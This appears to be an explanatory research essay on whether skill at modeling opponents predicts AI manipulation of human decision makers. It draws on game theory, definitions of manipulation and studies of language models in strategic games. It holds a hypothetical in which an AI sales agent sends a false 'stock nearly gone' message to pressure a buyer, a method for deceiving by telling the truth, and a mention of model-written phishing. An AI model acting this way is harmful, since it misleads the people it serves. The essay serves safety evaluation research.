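# Opponent modeling skill as a precursor to AI manipulation of human decision makers

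## What would make opponent modeling a precursor to manipulation?

Opponent modeling means estimating how another player thinks or will act, and using that estimate, called an opponent model, to choose one's own moves. The survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017) describes how the research developed partly around games such as chess. The word "opponent" comes from that history, but the same methods apply to partners, customers and strangers.

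Manipulation is, roughly, influence that works by bypassing or impairing a person's reasoning. It is hard to test an AI system for manipulation directly, because a proper test needs human subjects and researchers cannot ethically do them real harm. Researchers could instead test for a precursor capability, a measurable skill that appears before a more dangerous one and helps to predict it. Opponent modeling is a plausible candidate because an AI that can tell what a particular person believes and will do next seems well placed to exploit that person. But "exploit" has a technical meaning in game theory that differs from the everyday one, and "precursor" can refer to at least four claims, some much easier to defend than others.

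### Exploiting a habit

In rock-paper-scissors, two players choose at the same moment. Rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper, and paper beats rock. If the loser of each round loses a point to the winner and a tie leaves the scores unchanged, the game is zero-sum, meaning one player's gain is always the other's loss.

Now take a player with a habit, who throws rock 50% of the time, paper 25% and scissors 25%. The typical way to build an opponent model, according to *Nonparametric Strategy Test* (2023), starts from counts of past throws, and after enough rounds the counts would settle close to those percentages. The rest is arithmetic:

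| Constant answer | Wins | Loses | Average points per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| Paper | 50% | 25% | +0.25 |
| Scissors | 25% | 50% | −0.25 |

Paper is the best response, the strategy that earns the most against a given strategy or prediction of the other players.

A player who doesn't want to count throws can choose each shape at random, a third of the time. If both players do this, neither can gain by changing strategy alone, which makes their strategies a Nash equilibrium. Uniform play earns 0 on average against any opponent, including the player with the habit and the best player in the world. *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) explains that in two-player zero-sum games, an equilibrium strategy always guarantees a minimum average payoff against any opponent. It adds that throwing paper more often would still seem desirable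 against someone who has thrown rock a thousand times in a row.

Leaning toward paper is exploitation in the technical sense, which means departing from equilibrium play to profit from a particular opponent's errors. If the other player notices and switches to scissors, a player who always throws paper loses one point every round, or 1,000 points over a thousand rounds, compared with an expected gain of 250 if the habit had held. Game theorists measure this risk as exploitability, which *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (2022) defines as the value of the game minus the strategy's worst-case payoff. Always throwing paper has an exploitability of 1, uniform play 0, and the opponent's habit 0.25. A player can compromise by throwing paper two thirds of the time and rock one third, which earns an average of about 0.17 points a round against the habit and loses at most 0.33. Poker researchers look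 for such compromises with a method called restricted Nash response.

The opponent model can also be wrong in a way that more data will not fix. If someone throws rock, paper and scissors in strict rotation, each makes up a third of their throws. A model that only counts throws cannot distinguish this player from an equilibrium player, even though every throw is predictable.

A player's predictability, winnings and exploitability are separate measurements, and a good score on one leaves much uncertain about the others. In *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors*, Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023) pitted 43 old tournament programs against each other in matches of 1,000 rounds. The best, Greenberg, averaged 288 points a match, and the opponent that did best against it took fewer than 4. Phasenbott also did well, averaging 232, but one opponent could take about 112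 points from it. The bot that always threw rock lost all 1,000 rounds to one opponent. The bot that played at random lost almost nothing but couldn't profit from any opponent. The researchers then trained a neural network to predict each program's next throw. It was right every time about the bot that always threw rock, and its accuracy on the programs that human contestants had entered ranged from 48% to 94%.

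People are closer to the habitual player than to the random one. Human players cannot randomize fully, as *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) notes, and they bring beliefs and preferences that a rival can study in their past matches. They also lack the protection that uniform play gives in rock-paper-scissors, because that equilibrium guarantee applies to two-player zero-sum games. Most dealings between a person and an AI system are not zero-sum, since both sides can gain from good advice. No known way of reading an AI system's messages guarantees a person against loss while keeping the benefits intact.

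### What counts as manipulation

The player in the example who keeps answering with paper is not manipulating anyone, because accounts of manipulation start from influence, and the other person goes on throwing rock exactly as often as before. But a player who feints, throwing rock four times to plant an expectation and then exploiting it, has influenced the opponent by trickery. Even then the trick need not be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised by the philosopher Robert Noggle in 2026) mentions trickery in games and athletic contests as a case where the usual presumption against manipulation may not apply at all, presumably because the players agreed to that sort of contest.

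*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), provides convenient working definitions for AI systems. Rational persuasion supplies facts, reasons and evidence, and succeeds only if these hold up to the person's own scrutiny. Manipulation bypasses or impairs the person's ability to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. Deception is manipulation that deliberately causes false beliefs. Nudging changes how a choice is laid out, as when a cafeteria manager puts the healthier food at eye level.

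The definitions leave some cases unclear. A manipulator can say only true things. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who mentions real, recent plane crashes to keep a traveler from flying. Nudges are also contested. Some evidence suggests that patients choose an operation more often when the surgeon quotes a 90% survival rate rather than a 10% fatality rate. The two figures carry the same information, and philosophers have not settled whether deliberately choosing the first is manipulative.

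Such cases reflect different ideas of what manipulation is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts most accounts into three families, which treat manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure that falls short of coercion. Noggle's 1996 account treats it as trickery. A manipulator, on this view, tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the norms that govern them, for example by getting the person to believe something false or feel unwarranted guilt. His broader 2025 account treats manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake. This can include pressure, since giving in against one's better judgment is also a mistake. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, whose view has been especially influential in debates about technology, define manipulation as hidden influence, which the target is not conscious of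 and could not easily become conscious of.

Carroll and colleagues boil the disputes down to four questions one can ask about an AI system.

One consideration is whether training gave the system an incentive to influence people. A recommender system rewarded for engagement may do better if its users become more predictable, which gives it an incentive to make them so. But a system may lack the data or capacity to act on such an incentive, and it could in principle do something manipulative by accident without having one.

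Carroll and colleagues use a modest sense of intent, in which a system intends an influence if observers can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behavior affects some objective. There is no agreed way to measure this. But if the definition of manipulation leaves intent out, it includes random exploratory actions that happen to mislead someone, which seems too broad.

They think manipulation probably has to be covert, because a person who knows about the influence and meaningfully assents is being persuaded, and one who knows and does not assent is being coerced. But most speakers would call guilt trips, nagging and peer pressure manipulative, even though these are rather hard to miss and people often resist them. The encyclopedia entry raises the same objection to the hidden-influence view.

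Harm is a difficult test for manipulation. Switching organ donation from opt-in to opt-out raises registrations by relying on inertia, and many would call the result good. Saying that a person ended up worse off also requires a baseline for how their views would have developed otherwise, and choosing that baseline is partly a value judgment.

Two laboratories measuring manipulation can run the same conversation and classify it differently. I think covertness matters most for opponent modeling as a philosophical question, but for testing, intent matters at least as much, because a system that plans around a model of the person is the clearest available case of intent.

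Manipulation can also work without a model of the individual. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tests variations of a platform's content, layout and notifications and keeps whichever ones increase some target behavior, such as buying a product or voting for a candidate. It could easily settle on features that would look manipulative if a person had chosen them. The algorithm needs only an average response rate for each variation, and has no estimate of what any particular user believes or will do next.

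### Four claims in one word

The last example, trial and error across millions of users, looks like a counterexample to the strongest version of the precursor idea, that manipulation requires opponent modeling. If that version were true, a poor score on a test of opponent modeling would be reassuring, because a system that cannot model people could not manipulate them. Modeling may still be necessary for manipulating a wary person over a long conversation, where a standard trick fails and each reply requires a new guess about what the person now thinks. Researchers could test this by removing the system's information about the person, or its ability to use that information, and checking whether success falls to the level of a control group.

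The sufficiency claim is that any system that models people well enough will manipulate them. If that were true, a high score would be alarming in itself. The claim is easy to refute, at least on a small scale. The neural network that Lanctot and colleagues trained could predict every move of the rock-throwing bot, but it took no part in the games. Stronger evidence against the claim would be a system that predicts people accurately but fails to influence them, or one that has every opportunity to mislead them and does not.

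The more interesting claim is the causal one, that better modeling makes attempts at manipulation more successful, other things being equal. The right test is an experiment that holds the system, the topic and the instructions fixed, varies only the quality of the opponent model, and compares how far people's beliefs or choices shift. Studies of personalized messages come fairly close. Their results are mixed, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), with some finding a gain of about 3 percentage points and others little or nothing. Giving a system facts about a person is different from improving its ability to reason about that person, so these results are weaker evidence against the causal claim than they may seem. They should still lower one's confidence that the effect is large. If the causal claim is true, weakening the modeling skill would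 reduce the danger. If the skill is necessary for manipulation, removing it would remove the danger. Showing that the skill is sufficient for manipulation, or only correlated with it, would not show that weakening it helps at all.

Finally, modeling could be only a statistical predictor of manipulation. Systems that score higher on it might also manipulate more successfully because both abilities improve as systems grow. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which each tenfold increase in training computation raised persuasiveness by around 1.8 percentage points. If opponent modeling also improves with computation, the two will rise together even if neither affects the other. Testing the claim would require scores on both abilities from many systems, and it would be hard to show that the modeling score improves on a forecast based on training computation or general ability alone. To serve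 as a precursor, the skill would also have to appear in an earlier model release than the danger, however strong the correlation.

The definition of a precursor capability requires only that this last claim hold and that opponent modeling skill appear before manipulation does. That standard is easy to meet, and a correlation that meets it can fail without warning. For example, a developer might train a system specifically to persuade without changing its opponent modeling score.

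### From skill to harm

Suppose an AI agent sells machine parts by chat, and a purchasing manager is deciding whether to order. Five things have to happen for the agent to manipulate her using an opponent model.

1. It infers her state of mind: from her questions, she fears that a shortage will stop her production line.
2. It predicts her choice: left alone, she will ask two other suppliers for quotes and order on Friday.
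3. It plans an intervention: a message claiming that stock is nearly gone would make her order today at full price.
4. It has the means: it can message her, it has her attention, and nobody checks its claims about stock.
5. It is disposed to go through with it, and sends the false message.

Planning how to influence someone takes more than predicting what they will do. In rock-paper-scissors, prediction is enough because a player can work out the best response to an opponent's habit from the payoffs, without having to change the habit. A count of the opponent's past throws gives the odds of rock on the next round, but it doesn't show how the opponent would react to hearing "I'm going to throw paper." The seller needs to know how the manager would respond to something that has not happened yet. Psychologists use the term "theory of mind" for the basic ability to attribute beliefs, desires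 and intentions to others and use them to explain or predict behavior. Planning theory of mind also uses a causal understanding of those mental states to choose an intervention that changes what someone does. A test that covers only inference and prediction can therefore miss the ability that matters most to a manipulator.

A skillful plan also does not have to be manipulative. After making the same inference about the manager's fear, the agent could offer her a written guarantee of the delivery date, which she can examine and compare with other offers. This is rational persuasion, and it relies on an equally good model of her.

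The chain fits how Bengio and colleagues break down a more extreme risk, AI systems escaping human control. They separate a system's capabilities from its propensity to use them harmfully and from the environment that gives it the opportunity, and they list theory of mind, persuasion and deception as separate capabilities. Inference, prediction and planning are capabilities. Means belong mostly to the environment. A company can change them overnight by giving an agent access to customers' inboxes, without changing what the agent can do on a test.

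Different parties can also supply different links. The same report reproduces a phishing email that a language model wrote from an AI-generated profile of its target. In a real fraud, the criminal supplies the intention and the mailing list, and the model only needs to be good at profiling and writing. A model with no tendency to manipulate on its own could still be dangerous if it complied with a criminal's request.

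A test of opponent modeling skill reveals less about a model's disposition to manipulate than about the other links between that skill and manipulation. Carroll and colleagues point out that a training incentive to manipulate does not settle whether a model has this disposition. Success at influencing people does not settle it either, since Akbulut and colleagues found that how often a model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how much it changed people's beliefs or behavior.

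## How do level-k models predict what people will do in a game?

Counting someone's past throws works in rock-paper-scissors because the players meet many times. When strangers meet only once, there are no past throws to count, so predictions need a general account of how people reason about each other. Nash equilibrium assumes that players best-respond to their beliefs about the others and that those beliefs are correct. The level-k model also assumes that players best-respond, but it allows their beliefs to be wrong. A level-0 player follows a simple rule, such as choosing at random. A level-k player best-responds as if everyone else were at level k−1, so every player above level 0 believes they are thinking exactly one step further than everyone else.

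### Two thirds of the average

The best-known test of the model is a guessing game called the beauty contest. The name comes from the economist John Maynard Keynes, who compared the stock market to a newspaper contest in which people guess which faces others will judge most beautiful. In the laboratory version, each player picks a number between 0 and 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins a prize.

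Level-0 players choose at random, so their guesses average 50. A level-1 player expects that average and guesses two thirds of it, 33.3. A level-2 player expects everyone to guess 33.3 and guesses 22.2, and a level-3 player expects 22.2 and guesses 14.8. A level-k player guesses 50 × (2/3)^k, which shrinks toward 0 as k grows. *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests* (2026) gives examples of level-1 and level-2 reasoning. The level-1 speaker expects the others to choose about 50 or 55 and proposes "something like 35." The level-2 speaker thinks the others will work their way down to 40 and wants to play two thirds of that.

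The equilibrium argument starts from the top of the range instead. The average cannot exceed 100, so guessing above 66.7 never helps. If everyone sees this, the average cannot exceed 66.7, and guessing above 44.4 never helps either. Repeating this reasoning forever eliminates every number except 0. If all players guess 0, they share the prize, and nobody can gain by changing only their own guess.

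In *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, Nagel (1995) ran classroom sessions with groups of 15 to 18 people and offered the winner of each round 20 German marks, about $13. In the two-thirds version, which 67 people played, the average first guess was 36.73, and nobody chose 0. Almost half the guesses were close to 33 or 22, with few in between, and at most a tenth of the players used three or more steps of reasoning. The best guess would have been about 25, so the players near level 2 were close to optimal.

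Nagel also changed the multiplier, which helps show whether the clusters near two numbers were a coincidence. When the target was half the average, the mean guess fell to 27.05, and when it was four thirds of the average, the mean rose to 60.12. The four-thirds version is more informative because the elimination argument cannot rule out any number. Players who started from 50 and multiplied by four thirds once or twice would still move up to 66.7 or 88.9, and Nagel found guesses clustering around the predicted steps in that version too.

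Results for groups of players are similar in other games. The economists Dale Stahl and Paul Wilson (1994) studied ten games in which each player had three options. They classified roughly a quarter of the players as level 1, half as level 2 and a quarter as equilibrium players, according to the literature review in *On the Persistence of Strategic Sophistication* (Georganas, Healy and Weber, 2015).

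Miguel Costa-Gomes and Vincent Crawford (2006) made the levels easier to distinguish by having people play 16 two-person guessing games, each with its own ranges and multipliers. In one game, you choose between 100 and 500 and want to hit 0.7 times the other person's number, while the other person chooses between 300 and 900 and wants to hit 1.3 times yours. A level-1 player takes the midpoint of the other's range, 600, and guesses 420. A level-2 player expects a level-1 opponent to guess 1.3 × 300 = 390, and guesses 273. Players are unlikely to choose a number like 273 by accident, yet 48.9% of the guesses in the comparable parts of their data exactly matched a level-1, level-2, level-3 or equilibrium prediction.

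When Georganas and colleagues ran six games of this kind with 116 Ohio State undergraduates, only 14.2% of guesses exactly matched a level-k prediction, though that is still far above the 0.7% expected from random guessing. They suspect that Costa-Gomes and Crawford found more exact matches because of the instructions they gave. Participants in that earlier study read 19 screens of instructions and had to pass a test on calculating their own and their opponent's best responses before taking part. If Georganas and colleagues are right, part of the model's success came from teaching people to reason the way the model assumes.

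### Mixing the levels

The level-k model has an odd feature, which is that beliefs get worse as reasoning gets deeper. A level-5 player believes that everyone else is at level 4, although almost nobody is. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, let each player expect a mixture of all the lower levels. The share of players who do k steps of thinking follows a Poisson distribution,

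f(k) = e^(−τ) × τ^k / k!

where τ is the average number of steps. A k-step player knows the relative sizes of the groups below and ignores the possibility that anyone thinks as far or further. In symbols, the player's belief about the share of h-step players is f(h) divided by f(0) + f(1) + … + f(k−1), for every h below k.

With τ = 1.5, a two-step player expects 40% random guessers and 60% one-step players. Their combined average is 40, so the player guesses 26.7. The same arithmetic gives the other rows:

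| Steps | Share of players | Cognitive hierarchy guess | Level-k guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 50 (average) | 50 (average) |
| 1 | 33% | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 25% | 26.7 | 22.2 |
| 3 | 13% | 23.9 | 14.8 |
| 4 | 5% | 22.8 | 9.9 |

As the level rises, level-k guesses approach 0, while cognitive hierarchy guesses level off near 22.3, which is two thirds of the whole population's average guess of 33.5. In the cognitive hierarchy model, deep thinkers have nearly correct beliefs about the other players, and reasoning beyond three or four steps gains them almost nothing. *Visibility Design and Strategic Reasoning* (2026) joins the two models with a single parameter. At one end of its range, players put all their weight on the level just below their own, as in level-k, and at the other they weight the lower levels by their true frequencies, as in cognitive hierarchy.

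Across 24 sets of beauty contest data, Camerer and colleagues found a median τ of 1.61. Values between 1 and 2 explained results from nearly 100 games, and the researchers suggested 1.5 as a reasonable guess for a new one. The same range accounts for games where people play close to equilibrium right away, such as deciding whether to enter a market that has room for only some of them. They acknowledge that the simpler assumption, that everyone else is exactly one level down, fits the data about as well, so good predictions of group behavior don't show which beliefs individual players hold.

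### Why the deepest thinker can lose

Suppose that in a large beauty contest 30% of players guess 50, 40% guess 33.3 and 30% guess 22.2. The average is 15 + 13.3 + 6.7 = 35, and the target is two thirds of that, about 23.3.

The level-2 players miss the target by 1.1. A newcomer who reasons one step further and guesses 14.8 misses by 8.5. One who reasons all the way to the equilibrium guess of 0 misses by 23.3, which is worse than the level-1 players, who miss by 10. A newcomer who estimates the mixture of levels correctly guesses 23.3 and hits the target. Players therefore do best by judging how deeply the others are thinking, and reasoning past that point makes their guesses worse.

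In Georganas and colleagues' experiment, players classified as level 2 had the highest expected earnings because most of their potential opponents were classified as level 1. The best guess depends on how opponents reason, so a guess of 0 is weak evidence of skill at opponent modeling, though it does show an ability to find equilibria. This applies both to people and to the language models that researchers now enter in such contests. Against ordinary people, a guess of 0 may even be evidence that the player lacks skill at opponent modeling.

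### Isolating depth

A guess of 22 in the beauty contest is ambiguous because the player may have reasoned two steps from 50, started from another number, or had a hunch. Arad and Rubinstein (2012), in *The 11–20 Money Request Game*, designed a game to remove most of this ambiguity. Two players each ask for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receive that amount. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets an extra 20 shekels.

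The obvious request is 20, which makes it a natural level 0. The best answer to 20 is 19, the best answer to 19 is 18, and so on, so each step only requires subtracting one. A player doesn't need to be certain about the other's level. For example, 18 is the best request for someone who thinks there is a better than 52.5% chance that the other will ask for 19. The other player doesn't pay the bonus, so concern for fairness should not interfere. No pair of fixed requests forms an equilibrium (in equilibrium, players randomize), which removes an attractive alternative to step-by-step reasoning.

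Arad and Rubinstein gave the basic game to 108 economics undergraduates in Tel Aviv who had not studied game theory. They also tried two variations. In the cycle version, a player who asks for 20 can win the bonus too, if the other asks for 11. In the costless version, every number below 20 pays a flat 17 shekels before any bonus, so each step down from 19 costs nothing.

| Request | Level | Equilibrium, basic and cycle | Basic | Cycle | Costless |
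|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 5% | 6% | 13% | 15% |
| 19 | 1 | 10% | 12% | 47% | 40% |
| 18 | 2 | 15% | 30% | 22% | 21% |
| 17 | 3 | 20% | 32% | 10% | 9% |
| 11–16 | 4 to 9 | 50% | 20% | 7% | 16% |

In the basic game, three quarters of the students chose 17, 18 or 19. Almost all who chose 18 or 19 explained their choice by step-by-step reasoning, as did 77% of those who chose 17. Those who chose lower numbers were mostly guessing. Only one student described taking four steps to reach 16.

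The limit of three steps looks robust, and the costless version makes it unlikely that people stop merely to save a shekel. Arad and Rubinstein connect the limit to how hard people find nested sentences of the form "A thinks that B thinks that A thinks…", but they concede that a player only needs to keep the result of the last step in mind, not the whole sentence. They think people stop because they do not expect others to go beyond two steps.

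The students' depth of reasoning below that ceiling was much less stable. Most had played at levels 2 and 3 in the original game, but both variations made 19, the level-1 choice, the most common. The variations changed the payoffs only slightly and left the level-k sequence of 20, 19, 18, 17 the same. Apparently the new rules made 20 look more attractive, so players expected more of the others to choose it and stopped after undercutting it once.

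### Whether a person has a level

A model can accurately predict how a group will behave but be of little use for predicting any one member. How well an AI system can predict a particular purchasing manager depends partly on whether the level she shows in one situation carries over to the next.

Georganas and colleagues tested this with their 116 students. Besides the guessing games, each student played four "undercutting" games. In the simplest, both players pick a number from 1 to 7. A player wins $10 from the other by picking exactly one less, except that the winning answer to any number above 4 is 4. A level-1 player chooses 4, a level-2 player 3, and a level-3 player 2, while the equilibrium is 1.

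Students' levels were fairly steady across the undercutting games. A student showed the same level in two of them 58% of the time, compared with 26% if levels were random draws. In the guessing games the figure was 35%, barely above the 31% expected from chance. A student's level in an undercutting game matched their level in a guessing game 27% of the time, slightly less often than expected from chance. The ranking of players did not carry over either. If Ann showed a higher level than Bob in the undercutting games, Bob was slightly more likely than Ann to show the higher level in the guessing games.

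Stahl and Wilson had earlier reported more stability, with 35 of 48 players keeping their type in a second set of games. But they used a generous standard, counting a player as stable if the later choices left at least a 15% probability of the same type. By contrast, a large study of rock-paper-scissors games between Facebook users found that most players' strategies did not consistently match any single level, according to an earlier version of Georganas, Healy and Weber (2014).

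Five short tests of intelligence and strategic ability mostly failed to predict the students' levels. One exception was a test psychologists use to detect difficulty in reading others, which asks people to name the emotion shown by a pair of eyes. Students classified as level 0 or 1 in the undercutting games scored lower on it, as one would expect if level-k reasoning draws on theory of mind. But this was one of only two significant results among ten comparisons, and it did not hold in the guessing games.

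Part of the instability may come from treating a level as a measure of ability when it also reflects beliefs about other players. Someone who guesses 33 in the beauty contest may be unable to think further, or may reason all the way to 0 but expect the others to guess at random. Alaoui and Penta (2016) separate ability from belief in *Endogenous Depth of Reasoning*. In their model, people act as if they weigh the effort of another step of thinking, which depends on their ability, against its benefit, which depends on the payoffs. Their choice in the game depends on how many steps they take, called their depth of reasoning, and on how many they think their opponent took. The paper's experiments varied the payoffs and what players believed about their opponents, and the results supported the model.

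A person's observed level is therefore closer to a minimum than to a measurement of how deeply they can reason. Someone who plays at level 1 against a stranger may play at level 3 against an opponent they think is clever. Georganas and colleagues found some evidence of this in undercutting games, where students' choices were closer to equilibrium when they were told they faced the top scorer on the tests than when they were told they faced the bottom scorer. They found no clear shift in the guessing games, and neither test scores nor levels predicted who would adjust.

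Experience also changes behavior, though not necessarily by making people think more deeply. Nagel's groups played four rounds and saw all the numbers after each one. In one two-thirds session, the average fell from 39.7 to 28.6, then 20.2, then 16.7. But the players had a new starting point each time, the previous round's average, and measured from there, the most common depth stayed at two steps throughout. Most changes fit a simpler rule, in which players who had aimed too high or too low relative to the last average adjusted in the opposite direction the next time. Other experiments do find rising levels. Across 22 different games, Juin-Kuan Chong and colleagues found higher average levels in the second half than in the first.

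If no fixed level describes a person well, a model might predict better by learning from data without assuming one. Jason Hartford, James Wright and Kevin Leyton-Brown (2016) trained a deep neural network on choices from many one-shot games, and it predicted people's choices better than the best earlier behavioral models, which relied on features experts had picked by hand. Drew Fudenberg and Annie Liang (2019) used machine learning to find games where an algorithm predicted well and the economic models failed. Those games led them to add a single parameter for risk aversion to a level-1 model, which closed part of the gap. Level-k seems to capture a real regularity in first moves but miss patterns that a more flexible model can learn. All of these models predict how a population will play a new game. Predicting one person's choices from a long record of their past ones is a different and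 in some ways easier task.

### Lying to someone who thinks one step less

In the beauty contest a player can only predict the others, but Vincent Crawford, whose guessing games appear above, had earlier used limited reasoning to explain how one player could mislead another. *Lying for Strategic Advantage* (Crawford, 2003) starts from the Allied decision in 1944 to feint at Calais and land in Normandy. Standard game theory has trouble explaining such lies when the message itself doesn't affect either side's payoff. The two sides want opposite things, so a rational defender should ignore whatever the attacker announces, which leaves a rational attacker no reason to lie.

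When players' reasoning is limited, the attacker has a reason to announce a landing site. A credulous defender believes the announcement, so an attacker who expects this announces Calais and lands in Normandy. A defender who expects that lie does the opposite of what the announcement suggests and guards Normandy. An attacker who foresees this can truthfully announce Normandy and land there while the defender waits at Calais.

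In some of the main cases Crawford analyzes, rational players exploit boundedly rational ones and are not fooled themselves. In others, the rational players' unpredictability protects everyone from exploitation, including the boundedly rational players, so having more skilled players in a population does not necessarily mean more victims.

The example also gives a rough estimate of how much an attacker gains by modeling each defender individually. Suppose 70% of defenders believe announcements, 30% invert them, and the attacker cares only about landing unopposed. An attacker who knows these proportions but cannot tell the defenders apart should always lie, and will succeed 70% of the time. An attacker who can identify each defender's type can lie to the believers, tell the truth to the inverters, and succeed every time. If 95% of defenders were believers, identifying types would add only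 5 percentage points. Modeling individuals helps most when people differ a lot, but the experiments on stability suggest that it is hard to do from a few observed choices.

The attacker who faces an inverter deceives by telling the truth. A test that checked only whether an AI system's statements were true would miss this deception, even though the statement works only because the attacker has predicted how the listener will misread it.

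## How well do language models judge the reasoning of other players?

In experiments from 2025 and 2026, recent language models could reason more deeply than most people, and they responded well to an opponent whose strategy they knew. They were worse at inferring that strategy from the opponent's moves, and their record against people was mixed. A model that guesses 22 in the beauty contest, for example, may have reasoned two steps, but the guess alone does not show whether the model would change its number for different opponents, or whether 22 would win.

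### How many steps the models take

*CHBench* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2025) fitted level-k and cognitive hierarchy models to 14,400 choices by six language models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B. The language models played each other in 15 small games: four classics, such as the prisoner's dilemma, and 11 games with random payoffs. The language models' average levels of reasoning ranged from 0.66 to 1.13 under level-k and from 0.44 to 1.25 under cognitive hierarchy, below the 1.5 steps that Camerer and colleagues suggested for people.

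These levels depended heavily on the set-up. Showing the models the results of earlier rounds raised all six averages. Letting each model first discuss the game with an adviser of the same type lowered five of the six, and GPT-4o's level-k average fell from 1.10 to 0.60.

Liu and colleagues measured levels of reasoning because winnings can be misleading. In one of their examples, one player chooses at random, and the other correctly predicts this and best-responds. The random player still earns 3 points on average and the better reasoner only 0.5, because the game's payoffs favor the random player.

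Newer models reason more deeply about other players. Kader and Lee (2024) repeated Costa-Gomes and Crawford's guessing games with models trained to reason, and found that the models reasoned about three steps deep, compared with fewer than two for people. Alekseenko and colleagues (2025) gave models and people beauty contest scenarios, in which lower guesses generally indicate deeper reasoning. The models guessed around 18 and the people around 37.

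However, a model can guess low without working through the game. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) argues that models retrieve a level associated with a type of game and then stick to it. The study tested six sizes of Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. In the beauty contest, guesses mostly fell as size increased, but the largest model guessed 44.4 at every randomness setting. That number is the result of two steps of elimination from 100, not a level 1 or level 2 guess, so assigning the model a level would misdescribe what it did.

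Teo's other game was a public goods game, in which four players decide over ten rounds how many of their 20 tokens to put in a shared pot. Each token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to every player, so a player always earns more by keeping tokens. People's contributions fell by 0.91 tokens a round, while the models' contributions rose slightly on average at every model size. The largest model responded to a stated average contribution about as strongly as people do. It also gave more when the game had no fixed end, but it almost never cut its contribution in a round announced as the last.

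Teo tested only small models from an older family. More capable models in a 2026 benchmark by Affonso did stop cooperating in the last round, so "static" probably describes current systems poorly.

### New games

Models may also do well in famous games because their training data contain decades of papers about those games. Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, therefore built games in which the published answers are wrong and each level of reasoning has its own move. In their version of the 11–20 game, requests range from 50 to 70 and the largest bonus goes to a player who undercuts the other by two, so the moves for successive levels are 70, 68, 66 and so on. In another game, five players sit in a ring and earn bonuses for asking for 3 less than one neighbor or 7 more than the other. The moves for successive levels are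 then 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16 and 13, a sequence that can't be produced by repeatedly subtracting the same number.

The other two games were an auction in which losers also pay their bids and a bargaining game called Nash demand. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.6 27B and DeepSeek v4 Pro played all four games against simulated opponents from level 0 to level 9. In one condition, the instructions described how deeply the opponent reasons. In the other, the model had to infer this from 30 of the opponent's past moves. The table shows how often the models chose exactly the right move, as a range across the four models, using the least noisy histories.

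| Game | Opponent's level described | 30 past moves shown |
|---|---|---|
| Modified 11–20 | 49–91% | 81–91% |
| Ring | 41–87% | 55–66% |
| All-pay auction | 54–93% | 10–18% |
| Nash demand | 49–88% | 0.5–2.5% |

All the low figures in the middle column come from Claude Sonnet 4.6. It calculated the best responses correctly but tended to stop one step early, and it was within one level of the right answer at least 91% of the time. The other three models were exactly right in 71% to 93% of trials. Memorized answers cannot explain that result, since the required depth went up to ten steps and people rarely go beyond three.

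Models still rely partly on recall in the familiar versions of these games. Zhang and Sarkar cite work by other researchers who changed the payoffs of well-known games and found that models kept playing the textbook strategy. A good score in the standard beauty contest therefore reflects both calculation and memory, in unknown proportions.

The newest models in any of these studies also do well in games they cannot have seen. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) used a program to generate new two-player betting games and ran more than 40,000 matches among 12 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. The researchers could calculate an equilibrium strategy for 27 of the 50 games, and five leading models broke even against it in those games. But a player can break even against an equilibrium strategy without modeling the opponent.

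### Reading an opponent from their moves

The low scores in the right-hand column suggest that models struggle to infer how an opponent reasons, but some of those scores understate how close the answers were. In the auction, 78% to 90% were within one level of the target.

The Nash demand scores have a more basic problem, because a model that read the history correctly and maximized its average winnings would be marked wrong. In this game, two players each claim part of 20 points. If the claims add up to more than 20, the player who claimed less still gets 80% of their claim and the other gets nothing. The simulated opponents make random errors, and small errors are common because they barely reduce the opponents' winnings. Under the paper's formula, a level-1 opponent claims 19 only about 41% of the time and usually claims less. The scoring accepts only 18, the best response to 19, but against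 the opponent's full range of claims, 18 earns about 5.9 points on average and 15 earns about 10.5. In the modified 11–20 game, by contrast, a level-1 opponent chooses 68 about 96% of the time, and the models did well.

Other studies also find that models are better at using information about an opponent than at inferring it. *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) had models play repeated hide-and-seek with two hiding places against programs, some of which form beliefs about what the other player will do. The researchers could read those beliefs directly. On 54 decisions from recorded games, GPT-5.4 chose the better action 66.7% of the time when it had to estimate the program's belief, and 96.3% when it was given that belief. In a larger test, GPT-5.4's estimates were less accurate than always answering 50%. The first comparison used a small sample, and a simple rule could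 turn a supplied belief into a good move, but the gap is wide.

Xie and colleagues also found that play can improve without a better model of the opponent. After they trained a small Qwen model on good moves, its average result as the seeker against one of the harder programs rose from −13.5 to +2.3 points per match. A second version, also trained to name the opponent's strategy and predict its next move, played better too, but its reports of the opponent's beliefs were less accurate than giving the same guess every time. With only two actions, a player needs to know only which one is more likely, so a probability estimate that is far off but on the correct side of 50% leads to the same move as an accurate one.

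In the generated betting games, Shadarevian and colleagues had models play against fixed programs and sometimes disclosed the program's strategy. Models won an average of 0.72 more chips a game when the strategy was disclosed. In five games where the researchers could calculate the best response, GPT-5.4 got 81% of the way from the worst response to the best without disclosure, and essentially all the way with it. The models played single deals with no memory of earlier ones, so they had little to learn from. More reasoning about the opponent was not associated with higher winnings in these games.

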